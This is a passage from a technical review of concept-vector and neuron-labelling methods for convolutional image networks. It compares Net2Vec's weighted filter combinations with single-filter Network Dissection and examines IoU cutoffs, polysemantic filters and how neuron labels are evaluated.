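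Other versions from the same period differ in the details. Rabold and colleagues add a small cross-entropy term to the Dice loss. They also apply the sigmoid before enlarging the map, because the original order, enlarging first, gives too much influence to pixels along the edges of a predicted region. Repeated runs for one concept gave different vectors, so they scale the vectors from several runs to the same length and average them.

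In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) train their Net2Vec vectors with true cross-entropy, which brings back the logarithms and which they describe as more stable than the original loss. They keep the original size weighting and use no cutoffs. To save computing time, they resize both the activation maps and the labels to 80 by 80 positions instead of enlarging the maps to full image size.

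| | Fong and Vedaldi, 2018 | Schwalbe, 2021 | Schwalbe and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the weighted sum | ones and zeros | raw activations | raw activations |
| Loss | size-weighted, no logarithms | Dice | size-weighted cross-entropy |
| Optimiser | gradient descent with momentum | Adam | AdamW, a variant of Adam |
| Batch size | 64 | 8 | 256 |
| Passes through the data | 30 | at most 5 | 20 or 30 |

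The 2025 vectors also need few images. For PASCAL VOC, Schwalbe and colleagues train each vector on 50. They argue that this is enough because every position in an activation map is a training example. Each image has at least 256 positions, and a vector typically has no more than 500 weights. But neighbouring positions in a photograph are far from independent, and 50 photographs show only 50 settings. The same study found that vectors trained on ordinary photographs often depend on the background as well as the concept.

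## How much accuracy does the combination gain?

Fong and Vedaldi compared the two methods at each of the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of 682 concepts, they segmented the same images with the best single filter and with the full weighted combination, and computed the set IoU of each. They also compared the two methods' classification accuracy for 1,189 concepts. They learned the weights and chose the best filter on Broden's training images, then scored both methods on its validation images. Only the cutoffs were computed from all the images, which favours neither method because both use the same cutoffs.

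The table gives the share of concepts on which the combination did at least as well as the single filter.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi put the exceptions at "around 10%" of concepts. That is about right for classification but too low for segmentation, where the single filter did better on 24.3% of concepts in conv5, or about 166 of the 682.

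The percentages also count ties in favour of the combination, and some of those ties mean little because the best single filter scored about zero and the combination could hardly score lower. In the supplement, Fong and Vedaldi list ten conv1 filters that were each the best for more than 20 concepts. At least 18 of the scores in that list round to zero, for concepts such as "mattress", "forklift" and "bread rolls".

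The combination's advantage over the best single filter in segmentation shrinks with depth, partly because single filters segment concepts better in deeper layers. The best conv1 filter scores 0.016 for "person" and 0.006 for "sofa", while several conv5 filters score above 0.15 for more than one concept. The combination also segments small objects less well in the deeper layers.

### The size of the gain

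The largest improvements were 0.4 in set IoU and 0.5 in classification accuracy. Even for colours, which seem simple enough for one filter to detect, the combination scored up to four times as high as the single filter. The combination already did better in conv1. Scores generally rose with depth under both methods, with colours as the main exception. They also varied widely between categories.

The maximum gain in accuracy deserves some caution. Guessing gets 50%, so a gain of 0.5 means that accuracy either rose from chance to 100% or started below chance. Both happen easily when a concept has few images. Broden has 38 images per scene on average, and only some of them are validation images. The conv5 filter chosen for "indoor badminton court" got every validation image wrong, and the one for "tennis court" got every image right. Fong and Vedaldi point out that a single filter can reach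 100% on such small sets. The shares in the table are safer evidence because they cover all 1,189 concepts.

The 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC are a better test of individual concepts. For six of them (cat, chair, dog, horse, cow and train), the chosen conv1 filter was between 44% and 49% accurate, slightly worse than guessing. This is unsurprising for a filter that responds to a patch 11 pixels wide. Both methods improved in deeper layers for most of the 20 classes. Bottles and chairs remained hard to segment, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to Broden taking its images of them from more than one of the original datasets.

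### How many filters are enough

Most of the gain does not require all the filters. When Fong and Vedaldi used only the top-F filters of conv5, the average segmentation score peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. These peaks are approximate because the tested values mostly double from one to the next. For a peak at 8, the true optimum could lie anywhere between 4 and 16.

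For materials and parts, the score peaked with fewer than 256 filters. The main comparison uses all 256, so it understates what a combination can do in these two categories. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that having more weights to learn makes training less stable and more likely to end in a poor solution. Parts are hard because they are small, and materials are hard because they differ most from the objects that the network learned to classify.

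Individual classes varied more than the averages suggest:

- Airplanes and sofas kept improving as Fong and Vedaldi added filters.
- Birds and cows peaked at a small number of filters and then declined slightly, while TV monitors declined sharply.
- Bottles and chairs had low scores throughout and did best with a single filter.

Classification needed more filters. Accuracy levelled off by about 50 filters for most categories and by about 15 for scenes. This may be partly because scenes have few training images, which makes it hard to learn useful weights for additional filters. Averaged over all concepts, accuracy levelled off at 40 to 50 filters in every layer that Fong and Vedaldi tested this way.

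These figures had some influence on Mikriukov and colleagues, who used 16 filters as the standard size for a sparse version of Net2Vec when they compared methods on newer networks.

### Where the combination loses

A single filter is a special case of the weighted model, so when the combination is less accurate, the cause is usually the fitting. Either training missed a better set of weights, or the weights worked on the training images but not on new ones.

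When the combination segmented a concept worse than the best single filter did, Fong and Vedaldi usually traced the loss to one of two conditions. Some concepts had only 10 to 100 training images, too few to learn 256 weights reliably. Others covered less than 1% of the image on average, and training became unstable at that size. An object covering 1% of the image fills less than two of the 169 positions in conv5's grid, but about 30 positions in conv1's 55-by-55 grid. This difference in resolution helps to explain why such losses are more common in deeper layers.

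For classification, a shortage of training images explains almost every case where the combination did worse than the single best filter. Fong and Vedaldi examined 133 concepts for which this happened at conv5. Of these, 103 had at most 20 training images that showed the concept, and all but one had fewer than 100.

In conv5, a single filter segments 24.3% of concepts better than the learned combination does. For many of these concepts, this training procedure and dataset could not produce a good vector, so the percentage does not measure how many concepts the network stores in one filter.

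### Other networks

Fong and Vedaldi repeated the comparison on the last convolutional layers of VGG16 and GoogLeNet, using one version of each network trained on ImageNet and another trained on Places. The combination again outperformed the single best filter on average. GoogLeNet scored lower than VGG16, but its last layer has a coarser grid. When they used an earlier GoogLeNet layer with the same 14-by-14 grid as VGG16's, GoogLeNet scored higher. Differences in segmentation scores between networks therefore depend partly on grid size.

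Fong and Vedaldi also tested five self-supervised AlexNets, trained on tasks such as tracking moving objects or predicting sound. Combining filters multiplied their scores by 5 to 6, compared with 2 to 4 for the supervised networks. These multiples must refer to segmentation, since an accuracy that starts near 50% cannot triple. Fong and Vedaldi take the difference as a sign that self-supervised networks spread concepts over more filters.

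That is plausible, but a low starting score also makes the ratio larger, and self-supervised networks have few filters that detect objects. Suppose a combination raises one network's IoU from 0.01 to 0.055 and another's from 0.05 to 0.15. The first gain is 5.5-fold and the second threefold, yet the second network gains more than twice as much IoU. A higher multiple could mean that a concept is more distributed across filters, or just that the single filters are worse at detecting it.

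### Hundreds of weights against one filter

The combination has 256 fitted weights in conv5, while the single-filter method only chooses one of 256 filters. Scoring both on validation images removes the combination's most obvious unfair advantage, because weights that only fit the training images will fail there. Extra weights can even hurt, as the falling curves for materials and parts show. Classification accuracy also dropped in AlexNet's first two fully connected layers, which follow the convolutional layers and have 4,096 units each. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that these units are more distributed and that so many weights are harder to optimise.

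But the extra freedom affects what the gain means, because a weighted sum of 256 measurements may separate dogs from the rest of the picture even if the network never combines those measurements itself. The gain shows how much information about dogs a simple formula can extract from the layer. Fong and Vedaldi did not include an untrained network with the same design, which would have been a useful control because any gain there could not come from learned concepts.

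### The cutoff limits the single filter

In segmentation, the cutoff makes the comparison less fair because each filter marks only 0.5% of positions, which limits the score of even a perfect filter for a common concept.

Let $p$ be the share of all positions in the probe images that carry the concept's label, and suppose that $p$ is greater than 0.005. The filter marks a share of 0.005, so it can share at most that much area with the concept. The union of the two regions includes the whole labelled region, so it is at least $p$. Therefore

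$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{shared area}}{\text{area of the union}} \;\le\; \frac{0.005}{p}$$

The limit also applies to Net2Vec's set IoU, because the images it counts, those that contain the concept, hold the entire labelled area. The limit is approximate because enlarging the mask changes its area slightly and the validation images are only a sample.

It can be very strict for colours. With the eleven colour names that Bau and colleagues used, the average colour covers $1/11$, or about 9.1%, of all positions. A filter that marked 0.5% of positions, all of them in such a colour, would score $0.005/0.091 \approx 0.055$ and miss about 94% of the colour.

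A combination can get past this limit because different filters mark different positions. With $F$ filters, it can mark up to $0.005F$ of the positions on the small grid. Covering a colour of average frequency would take at least 19 filters, and more if their responses overlap. The finding that colours need 128 filters therefore partly reflects the cutoff, and does not by itself show that the network spreads colours over half a layer. The combination also gains from enlarging its map more generously.

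For most other concepts, the limit hardly matters. The average object appears in 491 of Broden's 63,305 images, or 0.8%. If it fills a fifth of each picture, it covers about 0.16% of all positions. This is well below the 0.5% that the filter can mark, so the formula sets no limit on the score. The average part appears in more images but fills less of each one. The limit matters for colours and for a few very common things, such as walls and sky. If walls covered 10% of all positions, the best possible wall filter would score 0.05.

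Real scores can also fall below the limit for other reasons. The best conv1 filter for grey scores 0.0038. Even if grey covered every pixel in Broden, the limit would be 0.005, so that filter must mark many pixels that are not grey. The best filter for red scores 0.0976, which is possible only if red covers no more than about 5% of all positions, making it rarer than the average colour.

### Single filters with other cutoffs

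The strict 0.5% cutoff suits its original purpose of finding a specific label for each filter. Zhou and colleagues varied the cutoff for the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. With a looser cutoff, more filters got general labels such as colours and textures. One filter responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but "brown" became the best label for both when weaker responses were included. With a tighter cutoff, the procedure identified fewer objects. These results don't show that 0.5% is the right cutoff for measuring how well a filter can segment a given concept.

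A fairer test would tune the cutoff for each pair of filter and concept. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did this in *GAN Dissection* for generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images instead of classifying them. For each pair, they used separate images to choose the cutoff at which the mask and the labelled region shared the most information, as a fraction of the total information in the two. One filter in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a generator of living rooms matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

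A fixed 0.5% cutoff would probably have made those scores impossible. By the formula above, an IoU of 0.34 would require the concept to cover less than 1.5% of all positions, and tables surely cover more than that in pictures of dining rooms. The result is still weak evidence of how far tuning the cutoff would raise the scores of AlexNet's filters, because each of these generators had learned only one kind of room, the labels came from another network, and the two filters are selected examples. Even with the fixed cutoff, the best train filter in a Places-trained ResNet reached 0.293.

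La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked at weaker responses too. They divided each filter's non-zero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm, and searched for the label that best matched each range. A label could combine up to three concepts, as in "black or blue or sky". These are the average scores for the last layer of ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet:

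| Activations used | Label | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | one concept | 0.05 |
| Top 0.5% | up to three concepts | 0.08 |
| Highest of the five ranges | up to three concepts | 0.09 |
| Fourth range | up to three concepts | 0.10 |
| Third range | up to three concepts | 0.12 |
| Second range | up to three concepts | 0.15 |
| Lowest range | up to three concepts | 0.27 |

The average over the five ranges is 0.15, three times the score with the fixed cutoff and one concept. Most of that increase does not reflect better detection. The lowest activations cover large areas, so they overlap with any common concept. In the lowest range, 93% of the filters checked had generic labels made up mainly of colours, and untrained networks produced the same kind of label in every range. The fairest comparison is between the top 0.5% and the highest range, both with labels of up to three concepts,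 where the score rises only from 0.08 to 0.09.

This suggests that a looser cutoff alone would not make the typical filter a good detector. But La Rosa and colleagues searched for the best label for each filter, while Net2Vec searches for the best filter for each concept. A filter's best label under the strict cutoff is likely to be one that suits that cutoff, so the experiment cannot show how much a tuned cutoff would help with colours or walls.

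### A test without a cutoff

Some measures don't require a cutoff. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) uses the AUC, the probability that a filter responds more strongly to a random example of a concept than to a random example of something else. In a ResNet18 layer, the labels chosen by AUC mostly had low IoU scores. A filter can thus distinguish a concept well from other things and still have a low IoU score.

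The most useful test of this kind for comparing single filters with combinations came before both Network Dissection and Net2Vec. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari looked for detectors of 105 object parts in an AlexNet further trained as an object detector. They counted every local peak in a filter's activation map as a detection, however weak. A small fitted model then adjusted the position and size of the box around each peak, and the box counted as correct if its IoU with a labelled part was at least 0.4. They summarised each filter by its average precision, which combines results over all cutoffs into one number from 0 to 100.

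They combined several filters by pooling their detections without weighting them. They searched for the set of filters with the highest average precision using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best candidates found so far.

| Average over 105 parts | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single filter | 9.0 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
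| Selected combination | 9.6 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| Filters in the combination | 6.9 | 19.1 | 24.0 | 24.6 | 18.8 |
| All filters pooled | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 |

In layer 5, the combination improved on the best filter by 27%, much less than the doubling or more in Net2Vec. The gain varied widely between parts. The combination raised the score for cows' heads from 24.6 to 41.7, but for people's heads and hair the search selected only one filter. Pooling all 256 filters gave less than half the best filter's score, because without weights every filter adds its false detections to the total.

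The 27% could overstate or understate the gain from combining filters. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues selected and scored the filters on the same training images, which favours combinations because there are more of them to choose from. But their combinations had no weights, so one filter could not cancel another's mistakes as it can in Net2Vec. The fitted boxes also helped the single filters, which averaged only 6.1 in layer 5 without them. Even so, combinations beat single filters in this test, where no fixed cutoff limited the single filters.

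It also confirms that small things are hard to detect. The average precision of the layer 5 combinations had a correlation of 0.7 with the size of the part relative to the object, though there were exceptions such as bicycle wheels, which are fairly small but reached about 60. These results did not involve Net2Vec's size-weighted loss, so that loss cannot be the only reason for low scores on parts.

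### The rerun on body parts

For parts, the original Net2Vec scores, which Schwalbe reproduced, were no higher than a model could get by marking every pixel. Such a model's mask contains the whole labelled region, so its score equals the share of the images that the concept covers. If a part fills 4% of its images, the model scores 0.04 without detecting anything.

The same baseline, marking every pixel, applies to every category. A colour in Broden appears on average in 59,250 images and covers about 9.7% of their area, so marking every pixel would score 0.097. A perfect single filter for a colour that common could reach only 0.055 because of the cutoff. One of AlexNet's conv5 filters scores 0.19 for dogs, but if dogs filled a fifth of their pictures, marking every pixel would score slightly higher. A filter that outlines part of each dog carries more information than marking every pixel,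 but set IoU does not always give it a higher score. The Net2Vec comparison does not include this baseline, which would make the scores much easier to interpret.

Schwalbe's revised recipe gave consistently better results on Broden's legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes, in both AlexNet and VGG16. Schwalbe calls them considerably better than earlier results on parts, but plots the scores and gives no figures. The networks and labelled images were the same kind as before, so the improvement suggests that earlier detectors missed much of the layers' information about body parts because they were poorly trained.

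Further tests used MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and added Mask R-CNN, a larger network that detects and outlines objects. Schwalbe generated the labels automatically as lines and dots along people's skeletons, so they were approximate. The vectors worked well for most body parts, but less well for hands and feet in the two smaller networks. Mask R-CNN did clearly better than both. Schwalbe notes that set IoU penalises errors on small objects more heavily and that a coarse grid lowers the score.

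Schwalbe tested whether small, distant people need different vectors from people close to the camera by training separate vectors for people of different apparent sizes. This did not consistently improve the scores and sometimes lowered them. In the best layers, the separate vectors also pointed in much the same direction as the vector trained on all sizes, with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. The networks seem to represent near and distant arms in largely the same way, so the low scores for small parts are probably due more to the coarse grids and the scoring than to a separate representation.

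The revised model would also allow a fairer test of single filters. It uses the raw activations and has a bias, so with only one filter it marks a position whenever $wA + b > 0$. When $w$ is positive, this means $A > -b/w$, where the cutoff $-b/w$ is fitted to the concept. But Schwalbe compared the new method only with the original Net2Vec, so it is still unclear how much single filters would gain from a fitted cutoff on Broden.

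## Where does reading one filter at a time mislead?

Calling a filter "the dog detector" implies both that it captures dogs fully, so no other filter is needed to find them, and that it captures dogs exclusively, so it responds to nothing else. Fong and Vedaldi separate these two claims. A filter that responded only to dachshunds would be exclusive to dogs but would miss most of them, while one that responded to every furry animal would find all the dogs but also respond to cats and sheep.

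Reading one filter at a time can suggest that a single filter captures a concept and that the filter responds only to that concept. For most concepts, the gains from combining filters count against the first claim. Testing the second claim requires other evidence, because Net2Vec scores a filter for "dog" only on pictures that contain dogs. People usually look at the images that activate a filter most strongly, which can make both claims seem better supported than they are.

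### More concepts than filters

Fong and Vedaldi's counting argument for combinations is that there are too few filters for each concept to have its own. If the 1,189 concepts in their classification tests were spread evenly across conv5's 256 filters, each filter would have 4.6 concepts.

The argument rules out AlexNet having a separate filter for every concept in Broden. But AlexNet learned to classify ImageNet photographs, a task that does not obviously require representing ticket counters or soap dispensers. It could still represent 256 concepts with one filter each.

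Counting how many concepts share a best filter has a similar weakness. Net2Vec assigns a best filter to every concept, however poor the match, so the 64 filters of conv1 must average 10.7 concepts each in the segmentation tests, whatever the network has learned. How unevenly the concepts are spread across filters is more informative. About 15% of conv1 filters, or roughly ten, were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a similar share were the best for at least 30 in classification. Assigning concepts to filters at random would produce fewer than one such filter on average in either task. In every layer except conv1 in segmentation, many filters were not the best for any concept.

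Concepts often share a best filter in conv1, probably because some filters there detect colours that many objects have in common. In the lists in Fong and Vedaldi's supplement, filter 37 is the best for 30 concepts, including "leaves", "field", "green", "grass" and "hedge". Filter 21 is the best for 44, including "red", "pink", "taillight", "telephone booth" and "meat".

A filter that is never the best for any concept can still be second best for many, or cancel another filter's false matches. Fong and Vedaldi suspect that such filters do little to detect distinctive features, but counting how often each filter is best isn't enough to show this.

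### Several meanings, or one without a name?

Conv5 provides better evidence that concepts share filters. Thirteen of its filters have a set IoU above 0.15 for more than one concept, on both training and validation images. The table gives their validation scores. The last column is a guess at what the concepts have in common, except for filters 66 and 248, where it follows Fong and Vedaldi.

| Filter | Concepts | Possible common feature |
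|---|---|---|
| 15 | polka-dotted 0.47, honeycombed 0.42, dotted 0.37, chequered 0.32, perforated 0.25, studded 0.20 | small repeated shapes |
| 30 | elephant 0.31, horse 0.18, cow 0.16 | bodies of large animals |
| 32 | swimming pool 0.31, aquarium 0.26, pool table 0.26 | areas of blue or green |
| 55 | tunnel 0.21, washer 0.18 | round openings |
| 66 | sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 | torsos of farm animals |
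| 109 | dog 0.19, cat 0.17 | fur or faces |
| 111 | silver screen 0.24, TV monitor 0.17, screen 0.17, monitor 0.15 | framed rectangles |
| 114 | dotted 0.27, polka-dotted 0.27 | dots |
| 130 | cat 0.26, dog 0.15 | fur or faces |
| 176 | sheep 0.20, dog 0.19, cat 0.17 | fur |
| 206 | viaduct 0.17, aqueduct 0.15 | rows of arches |
| 248 | labyrinth 0.28, swirly 0.18, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15, paisley 0.15 | circles and swirls |
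| 255 | striped 0.34, banded 0.20, zigzagged 0.17 | stripes |

Some of these filters overlap more in their labels than in the things they detect. "Dotted" and "polka-dotted" are nearly the same concept, as are "monitor" and "TV monitor". Because texture labels cover whole images, filter 15's score of 0.47 for "polka-dotted" means only that it marks 47% of those images' area.

It is harder to tell whether filter 248 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. A bicycle, a labyrinth and a paisley pattern look alike in one respect, though their names suggest no connection. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that such filters may detect a single coherent thing for which people have no clear label. All 13 lists could be read this way.

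A common feature is easy to find after seeing a list, though, so that interpretation needs testing on new images. If filter 248 detects swirls, it should respond to snail shells and spiral staircases, and much less to a bicycle seen from the front. If it has several separate meanings, new swirly objects should have little effect. Polysemantic filters are plausible in principle, since superposition would let a layer store more features than it has filters.

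Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, ran a test of this kind on a filter in ResNet-18. (Recent papers mostly call filters "neurons" and often average each activation map into one number per image.) The images that activated the filter most strongly suggested two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The researchers used an image generator to make new pictures from each description. The filter responded strongly to 98% of the curly-coat pictures but only 26% of the beard pictures. Beards probably seemed important because many of the curly-coated animals in the original images also had them.

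### The strongest images

People usually name a filter by looking at the images that activate it most. Gale and colleagues describe an early version of this method, which Zhou and colleagues used in 2015. Raters looked at the 60 images that activated each filter most, and the filter counted as an object detector if more than 75% of those images showed the same thing. One AlexNet filter qualified as a lamp detector, with lamps in 84% of its images.

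Gale and colleagues applied a similar measure to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, and found that the measure made filters look far more selective than they were. Each of the 1,000 classes has about 720 of these photographs, so even if the 60 that activate a filter most strongly all show lamps, they are only about 8% of the lamp photographs. The filter might not respond to the other 92% at all.

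A filter whose strongest responses are mostly to dogs may therefore still respond weakly to most dogs. It may also respond moderately to many other things, which never reach the top 60. Gale and colleagues looked for units that respond more strongly to every image of one class than to any other image. They found none that came close among some 5,200 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers. Earlier work had reported such units for letters and words, but in recurrent networks trained to remember several words at once.

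In segmentation, the best single filter has an individual IoU of 0 on many pictures that contain the concept. Fong and Vedaldi find that this often happens because the filter's activation doesn't pass its cutoff anywhere in the picture. Set IoU doesn't show these misses because it pools the areas of all the pictures.

The images that activate a filter most strongly can also show that its label is wrong. Filter 96 is the best single filter for "train" in conv5, but no actual train appears until its 27th strongest image. Anyone who named the filter from its top images would have called it something else. The learned combination for "train" did better, since most of its strongest images showed trains or things that resemble them, including buses and a washing machine. Its first and fourth images made little sense.

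Newer tools still rely on the images that activate a neuron most. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) crop these images to the relevant part, convert the crops into vectors with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and average the vectors. About 30 images were enough for a stable average on ImageNet. Even a stable average can be a poor guide to images that activate the neuron less strongly, and if the top images show two kinds of thing, it may match neither. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, and include a measure of polysemanticity in their tool.

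### An example from every tenth

Fong and Vedaldi address this by showing examples from the whole range of scores. They compute the individual IoU for every picture of a concept, discard the zeros, and sort the rest. A program then picks one picture at each tenth of the distribution, so nobody can choose the flattering ones.

For "dog" and "airplane", the learned combination's masks were informative at most levels, even in the lowest tenth, while the best single filter's masks made sense only towards the top of its range. Looking only at the strongest images would hide this difference, because single filters look good there too.

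The comparison covers few concepts (the supplement adds "house", "plant" and "train"), and Fong and Vedaldi judged the masks by eye. Discarding pictures that score 0 also helps whichever method has more of them. If a filter scores 0 on 40 of 100 dog pictures, the ten examples come from the other 60, whereas ten drawn from all 100 would include about four complete misses.

### Scores that accept a wrong label

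Automatic labels need a score that detects when a label is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A filter responds to the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Share of the filter's responses that show it | Share of its pictures that activate the filter | IoU |
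|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score does not distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second does not distinguish it from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU identifies "pet" as the best match. Raters who check whether a filter's strongest images fit a label are measuring the first score.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests, using neurons whose labels fitted them well. One test removed half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The other roughly doubled the positive labels by adding random ones, which makes the concept too broad. A usable score should drop in both tests. The table shows the percentage of neurons for which the score dropped, averaged over several vision and language models.

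| Score | Drops when labels are missing | Drops when labels are added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of strongest responses that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of the concept's examples that activate the neuron | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, concept against everything else | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five of 18 scores passed both tests: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the Dice coefficient and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures came from rare concepts, for which many scores barely change when the labels do. Passing is a minimum requirement and does not prove that a score is good. When Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known functions, such as those in a network's output layer, correlation best separated right labels from wrong ones.

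These results support Network Dissection's use of IoU, but they don't apply to Net2Vec's version, which counts only images that contain the concept. If half of the sheep pictures lost their labels, Net2Vec would compute the score on the other half, and on average the score would hardly change.

### Which labels survive testing?

Since about 2024, researchers have tested labels by generating pictures from them. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) compared a neuron's responses to pictures generated from its label with its responses to ordinary photographs, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance. In two ImageNet-trained ResNets, the two best labelling methods averaged between 0.93 and 0.96 over 50 randomly chosen neurons. MILAN, which uses a trained network to write descriptions, averaged 0.61 and 0.44. Labels were generally less accurate in earlier layers.

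Ji and colleagues measured how often the generated pictures push a neuron above a cutoff that only 1% of ordinary images exceed. These are their averages for the layer before the output in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50:

| Source of the labels | Generated pictures above the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.0% |
| MILAN | 46.1% |
| CLIP-Dissect, which matches images to words with CLIP | 57.9% |
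| Ji and colleagues, without the final check | 72.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, with the final check | 86.3% |

Even 45% is a strong result against a base rate of 1%, and it is hard to explain unless many of the Network Dissection labels capture something real. The 86.3% is less impressive than it looks because it is measured with the same score that the final check used to discard below-average descriptions. The 72.9% is fairer, but it also leaves out neurons with no clear preference, since Ji and colleagues kept only those whose 99th-percentile response was more than ten times their median.

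A neuron with a high rate responds to its concept, but it may also respond to other things. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) notes the same problem with average activation, which can be high for many different prompts. Generated pictures are also a poor test of whether a label is too narrow. A filter for farm animals would respond to generated sheep, so the label "sheep" would pass. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that ordinary photographs used for comparison may also contain the concept without being labelled for it.

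In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) tested how much neuron labels depend on the probe dataset. They resampled the dataset 100 times and relabelled neurons in a ResNet-50 each time. Network Dissection's labels changed less than CLIP-Dissect's, perhaps because the method uses the location of each concept. But Network Dissection's labels did worse in Ji and colleagues' test, so a stable label isn't necessarily the best description.

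### Filters that pass

Some units do respond reliably to the concept in their label. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, labelled 64 dense-layer units in a network trained on ten kinds of scene. A dense layer has no activation maps, so these units are not strictly filters. The researchers then collected images from Google for each label and confirmed the label if at least 80% of its images activated the unit. Of the 64 units, 32 passed, and 29 of those also responded significantly more strongly to the labelled concept than to other images.

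The same units often responded to other concepts. Of the 32 confirmed units, 18 were active for more than half of the images outside their labelled concept. A unit labelled "field" was active for 94% of field images and 75% of other images. A unit labelled "crosswalk" was active for 81% of crosswalk images and 23% of other images, the lowest rate for other images among the 32 units.

These percentages seem to count any response above zero, however weak. That would explain why, in the published results, the median response to other images is zero whenever fewer than half of them count as activating, and above zero whenever more than half do. The strength of the responses separates the concepts better. On average, the crosswalk unit responded about eleven times as strongly to crosswalks as to other images (3.20 versus 0.29). For the field unit, the difference was only about twofold.

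False alarms matter more when a concept is rare. Suppose one image in 20 shows a crosswalk. With the percentages above, only about 15% of the images that activate the crosswalk unit would contain one. If fields were equally rare, the figure for the field unit would be 6%, barely above the 5% expected from picking images at random. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) proposes reporting a probability of this kind with every label.

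The number of units that pass also depends on how the labels are produced. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), an earlier study with images from ADE20K, one of the datasets in Broden, reports 19 confirmed labels for the method that Sen Sarma and colleagues use, 8 for CLIP-Dissect and 27 for the language model GPT-4. Some of the CLIP-Dissect labels were wrong. For example, one unit labelled "dining" was active for 7% of dining images and 50% of the others. A label can therefore fail because it was a bad guess, not because the unit lacks a clear function.

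Editing photographs gives more direct evidence for individual filters. *LINE* (2026) shows examples from ResNet-50 in which an image generator removed only the labelled object from the scene. Removing the volcano reduced the "volcano" neuron's response almost to zero, and removing a steam train had the same effect on the neuron labelled for it. So the object, not the background, caused the response in those pictures. The edits don't show what else would activate the same neurons.

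Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked people to judge labels across the whole range of a neuron's responses. Having three people rate every image would cost about $600 per label. They cut the cost of the whole study from an estimated $108,000 to $720 by showing raters the most informative images and allowing for the raters' errors. Among the labelling methods they compared on two vision models, the best overall describes each neuron as a weighted mixture of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which reverses Net2Vec's approach of describing each concept as a weighted mixture of filters.

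## Are filters special, or would other directions do as well?

If a weighted combination usually marks a concept better than any single filter, the filters may be only one arbitrary way of dividing up what a layer computes. At each position in an image, AlexNet's conv5 produces 256 numbers, one per filter. They are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space whose axes are the filters. A concept vector is a direction in that space, and the layer's response along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ is the weighted sum $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}=\sum_k v_k a_k$.

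A direction between the axes can do something that no axis does. Suppose a layer has two filters, and three things activate them as follows:

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Sofa | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Rug | 0 | 5 | 4.0 |

Filter 1 responds most to the sofa and filter 2 to the rug, but the direction between them responds most to the dog. If concepts were spread equally across all directions, a randomly chosen direction would be as meaningful as a filter.

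### Random directions and the rotation test

Early evidence suggested that other directions do as well as filters. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2014) chose random directions in a layer and found the images with the largest response along each one. The images for a random direction had as much in common as the images for a single unit, so the researchers concluded that units are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

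Bau and colleagues tested this claim by rotating conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places:

1. Fill a 256-by-256 grid with random numbers from a normal distribution, and turn it into a rotation $Q$ with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes the rows perpendicular and gives each a length of 1.
2. Multiply the 256 activations at every position by $Q$. Each new axis is then a random weighted sum of all the old filters, with weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{256}=1/16$.
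3. Score the new axes on Broden as if they were filters, and count the distinct concepts they detect.

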